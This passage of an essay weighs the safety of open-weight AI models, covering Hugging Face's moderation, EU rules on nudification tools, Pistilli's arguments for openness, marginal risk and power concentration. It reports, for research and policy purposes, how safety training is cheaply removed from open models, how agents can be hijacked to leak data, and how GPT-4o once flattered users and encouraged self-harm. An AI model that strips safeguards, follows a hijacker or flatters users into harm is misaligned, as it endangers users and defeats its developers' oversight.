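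Lack of money is not much of an obstacle either. In June 2026 Delangue announced that the company's annualized revenue had passed $100 million. In September Nvidia agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that Hugging Face would remain an open platform for models from every developer.

Hassan, the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, asked for answers by 20 August. She asked how a Space was reviewed before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make such images, and how many it had removed. She also asked how a victim could notify the company, and whether Hugging Face, the person who runs the Space, or the developer of the model behind it was responsible for preventing misuse. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, took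 the matter to the European Commission, the police's reporting service for illegal online content and the media regulator, as Loupia (2026) reported the same day in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*.

Complaints about uneven enforcement are no longer limited to sexual images. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up, and it gave Stokel-Walker no explanation when he asked why.

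Until recently the law required little of a host. In 2025, sharing non-consensual sexual images was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had explicitly banned the distribution of tools for making them. By June 2026 Britain had passed such a ban, but it was not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers may not put an AI system on the European market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

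Enforcement has barely begun. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, Euronews reported in *UE : l’interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). If the ban covers Spaces, most of the popular image tools that AI Forensics audited would probably need safeguards they lacked in June. However, the duty falls on the "provider", and a Space may run one person's code with another's model on Hugging Face's computers. Regulators will have to decide which of them is responsible, a question Hassan put to Delangue.

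## Is open AI safer than closed AI?

That depends mostly on what the model can do. Most models on the Hub add little to the harm people can already do with other tools, and publishing them lets outsiders test and adapt them, so publishing them is probably good for safety. The case for keeping a model closed is strongest for the few that could give an attacker real help, because nobody can take the weights back once they are published. Pistilli has written at some length about the benefits of openness, but her two main posts on the subject don't discuss this irreversibility.

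### Pistilli's arguments for openness

Pistilli made her case mainly in those posts, which appeared on Hugging Face's site in 2025, and in a 2023 interview with The Good Robot, *Good corporations, AI ethics and value pluralism with Giada Pistilli*. She was thinking of chatbots, consent and discrimination rather than cyberattacks or weapons. In the interview, she recalls telling a conference that people should focus on concrete problems such as discrimination and climate change instead of superintelligence, and a male philosopher interrupting to call her irresponsible.

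Her first argument is that outsiders can inspect open systems. In *Preserving Agency* (September 2025), she addresses the objection that publishing a safety mechanism helps people get round it. She replies that security systems that rely on secrecy are "fundamentally brittle", and that the best ones stay secure even when everyone knows how they work. If a company hides a safeguard, only the small team that built it can test it.

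The comparison with computer security holds only in part. A bank can publish its encryption method because it keeps the key secret. Someone who downloads a model has all of it, and can remove a safeguard instead of finding a way around it. So Pistilli gives a good reason to publish how safeguards work, but a weaker reason to publish weights. Developers of closed models could also publish how their safeguards work. But researchers do benefit from having the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the best available.

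In *Consent by Design* (April 2025), Pistilli applies the same argument to personal data. She writes that closed companies keep their consent practices "hidden behind corporate walls", while anyone can examine and criticise those on the Hub. One tool there, the Space Privacy Analyzer, uses a language model to read a Space's code and summarise what happens to visitors' data. Another lets programmers check whether their work is in The Stack v2, a 67-terabyte collection of public code, and ask for its removal.

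These tools are useful, but removal applies only to future versions of The Stack, so older copies still contain the code. Programmers also can't object unless they know the collection exists. Pistilli reports that Spawning, a registry for keeping work out of AI training data, had recorded about 80 million opt-outs, most of them through deals with platforms and only around 40,000 from individual artists. Openness lets people check how others have used their work, but few individuals seem to do so.

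Pistilli also argues, in keeping with her value pluralism, that communities should be able to build AI around their own values. In the interview she mentions groups working on under-represented languages, such as Masakhane, which focuses on African ones. Open weights let such groups retrain a model without asking the developer's permission, but they let anyone else do so too, including the people who re-uploaded thousands of likeness models. Pistilli says that good AI "needs to be linked to a good use", and points to licences with use restrictions as one way to make that link. Such restrictions are hard to enforce, as BLOOM's licence showed.

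Her last argument is that developers can fit safeguards to their context. In *Preserving Agency* she imagines a companion chatbot that answers any mention of feelings by telling the user to seek professional help. This may suit someone in a crisis, but it is dismissive to someone who has had a stressful day. She would rather the chatbot explained its limits and kept talking. She also wants teachers and students, or patients and carers, to help set the boundaries.

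A company could do all of this with a closed model. Openness helps when the company won't, or when its rules don't fit the user's work. After an intrusion in July 2026, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so it had to use an open-weight model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

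Pistilli has said less on her own about whether openness spreads economic power. Despite its subtitle, "Why AI Safety Needs Community, Not Corporate Control", *Preserving Agency* is about who designs the safeguards. The wider claim about economic power is in the 2023 newsletter she wrote with eight colleagues. Delangue has also made it, telling TIME that efforts like Hugging Face are an essential counterweight to the big technology companies. Hugging Face also makes its case to governments in testimony and policy papers, some of which it gathered in its fifth ethics newsletter in 2023. These give the company's position, which may differ from Pistilli's.

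She is also more cautious than her subtitle suggests. When she announced the piece on her Hugging Face profile, she called open source a "promising (though not exclusive)" approach and said it wasn't a silver bullet. She accepted that top-down safety measures would still be needed in some cases, but didn't say which.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Casper and colleagues, who include Pistilli's Hugging Face co-author Avijit Ghosh, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone finds a similar fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a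 corrected version but can't make anyone switch.

Safeguards are also much easier to remove from an open-weight model. Some are separate filters that check requests or answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse, which further training can undo. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing, and others who did something similar with only about 100 examples.

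Casper and colleagues report that developers have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This abuse is already happening with fairly old technology, so the concern is not just speculation about future models.

Nobody can monitor how a model is used on private computers, so a developer who has published the weights usually learns of misuse only if somebody reports it.

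Hugging Face can't restore the developer's control, because its measures affect only the copy on the Hub. A downloaded copy keeps working without a connection to the site, and its owner can upload it again elsewhere. Gating can prevent some downloads, but one approved user can share the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Ethical openness should therefore work fairly well against people who give up after a failed search, but poorly against determined ones.

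This also limits the case against "all-or-nothing" release. Hugging Face's staff argued in 2023, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues again, that there are many ways to share a model. A developer can offer it through a chat service, let other programs send it requests, or let customers retrain it on the developer's own machines. The developer can reverse any of those steps, but can't reverse letting people download the weights. The developer therefore needs to do the most important checks before that step, when a host like Hugging Face often has no part in the decision.

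Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after a model is published. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. Casper and colleagues describe successes with biological knowledge, but also an attempt with gpt-oss that didn't work. The method may be even harder to apply to hacking, because attacking and defending a system require much of the same knowledge. With enough data and effort, someone can still undo the safeguards of any open-weight model.

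Closed models are not reliably safe either. Attackers still often get past their safeguards, and thieves could steal their weights, although nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. Keeping a model closed lets its developer respond to problems, but the public has to trust the developer to do so.

### How much harm does an open model add?

The main reply to these concerns is that critics should ask how much an open model adds to the harm people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. Researchers call this the marginal risk. A Stanford team applied the idea to open models in a 2024 paper in *Science*, which Tech Brew (2024) discussed with one of its authors, Rishi Bommasani. That year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, though it wanted the government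 to build the capacity to monitor them and act if needed.

Pistilli makes this reply briefly in *Preserving Agency*, writing that "truly malicious actors already have access to sophisticated AI systems". This is probably true of well-funded criminals and states, but it is less convincing for people with little skill or patience, who use whatever is easiest to find.

Marginal risk is a sensible test, and most open models pass it. A new text model that is weaker than dozens of others adds almost nothing to the supply of spam. But anyone applying the test has to consider harm to particular people as well as technical progress. A small add-on that produces pictures of one actress may greatly increase the harm she suffers, even though it does nothing to advance AI.

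For the most capable models, the answer depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which tracks the gap across many tests, puts the average at four months since January 2026. The gap may be longer on unfamiliar problems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

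Cybersecurity has drawn the most attention. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. Earlier open models had been six to ten months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't mean that the gap widened over the summer.

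A delay of several months gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has a model as good. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. But a delay doesn't limit how capable open models eventually become. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put open models at that level between August and November 2026.

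Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

An attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its refusals and avoid losing the account. The marginal risk of an open model should therefore be measured against what an attacker can actually get a closed model to do, rather than everything that model is capable of. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, and anyone with the weights could have removed stricter ones. An open model that is six months behind could add considerable risk by this measure, even though CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than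 the strongest closed American models.

Small increases in risk can also add up. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its best closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so OpenAI's release added little to what people could already download. The next developer can make the same argument by citing gpt-oss. Each release may look harmless compared with the last while the total risk keeps rising, so regulators should also track the total.

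A comparison on release day also can't settle the matter, because people keep retraining the model afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends fixed triggers for retesting a model, and the most intensive checks for any open model that surpasses the closed ones. It also notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available. So when people call the marginal risk low, they have often assumed this rather than measured it.

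*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest essay in AI Frontiers, defends openness even for the most capable models. It concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that governments should restrict them only on strong evidence of serious risk, and found little such evidence in August 2025. That rule is reasonable for most technologies but works less well for model weights, because the strong evidence may come only after people have downloaded them.

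Delangue is more optimistic. Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reported that he argued to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that open models help defenders, and that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Papadatos seems closer to the truth for now, since a defence protects only the organisations that have installed it.

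### Does openness spread power?

Other critics doubt that openness spreads power in AI more widely, one of the main benefits people weigh against these risks. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone does little to change who holds that power. Outsiders can examine, reuse and extend an open model, but a few companies still control most of the computing power and data needed to build one, and the channels through which it reaches customers.

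Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, repeated the point in February 2026. Whittaker (2026) says in *Open Source* that open-source software had arguably decentralised power, and that AI companies now borrow its reputation for something that works differently. A programmer with a laptop can change and rebuild many open-source programs, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and even running a large one takes expensive machines. Whittaker thinks the talk of openness reassures governments that fear dependence on American and Chinese companies, and distracts them from measures that would reduce that dependence.

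Whittaker thinks openness should be "the floor", so this isn't an argument for closed AI. She says it is useful to be able to study a model or run it without sending confidential data to a supplier. Signal uses a small open-source model to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. The model runs on the user's phone, and the pictures stay there.

Open weights give users some control over the model they already have, because the developer can't read their data, raise the price or withdraw the model, but they do much less to help anyone build the next one. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 38,000 from Mistral's models. Nearly all of this work depends on those three companies continuing to publish. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face strengthens Whittaker's case, since the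 main site for sharing open models would belong to the leading supplier of the chips that run them.

Pistilli doesn't answer this criticism in *Preserving Agency* or *Consent by Design*. Her arguments about consent and context mostly still hold, because they concern control over how a model is used. The 2023 newsletter's claim that openness decentralises power needs to be narrower. This also affects the case for safety, because a smaller benefit can justify less risk of irreversible harm.

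### The systems Pistilli thinks nobody should build

Pistilli doesn't defend every system that people could develop openly. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), she and three Hugging Face colleagues argue against building fully autonomous AI agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They sort agents into five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use, and then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it creates and runs new code, and people have given up all control.

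The four reviewed existing products and research and compared the benefits and risks at each level for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with a person, offer a better balance. Their main worry is safety, including loss of life. They also describe how an outsider could hijack an agent to steal confidential information, then use it to ruin the owner's reputation or find further victims.

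This position is firmer than the case-by-case judgement of ethical openness because it rules out a whole class of system in advance, whether open or closed. It is also harder to uphold once capable weights are public. Much of an agent's autonomy comes from the program around the model, and in the paper's simplified example, the highest level of autonomy takes two short commands, one to create code and one to execute it. The developer of a closed model can try to detect customers who build such agents and cut them off. With an open-weight model, everyone who downloads it has to choose not to build one.
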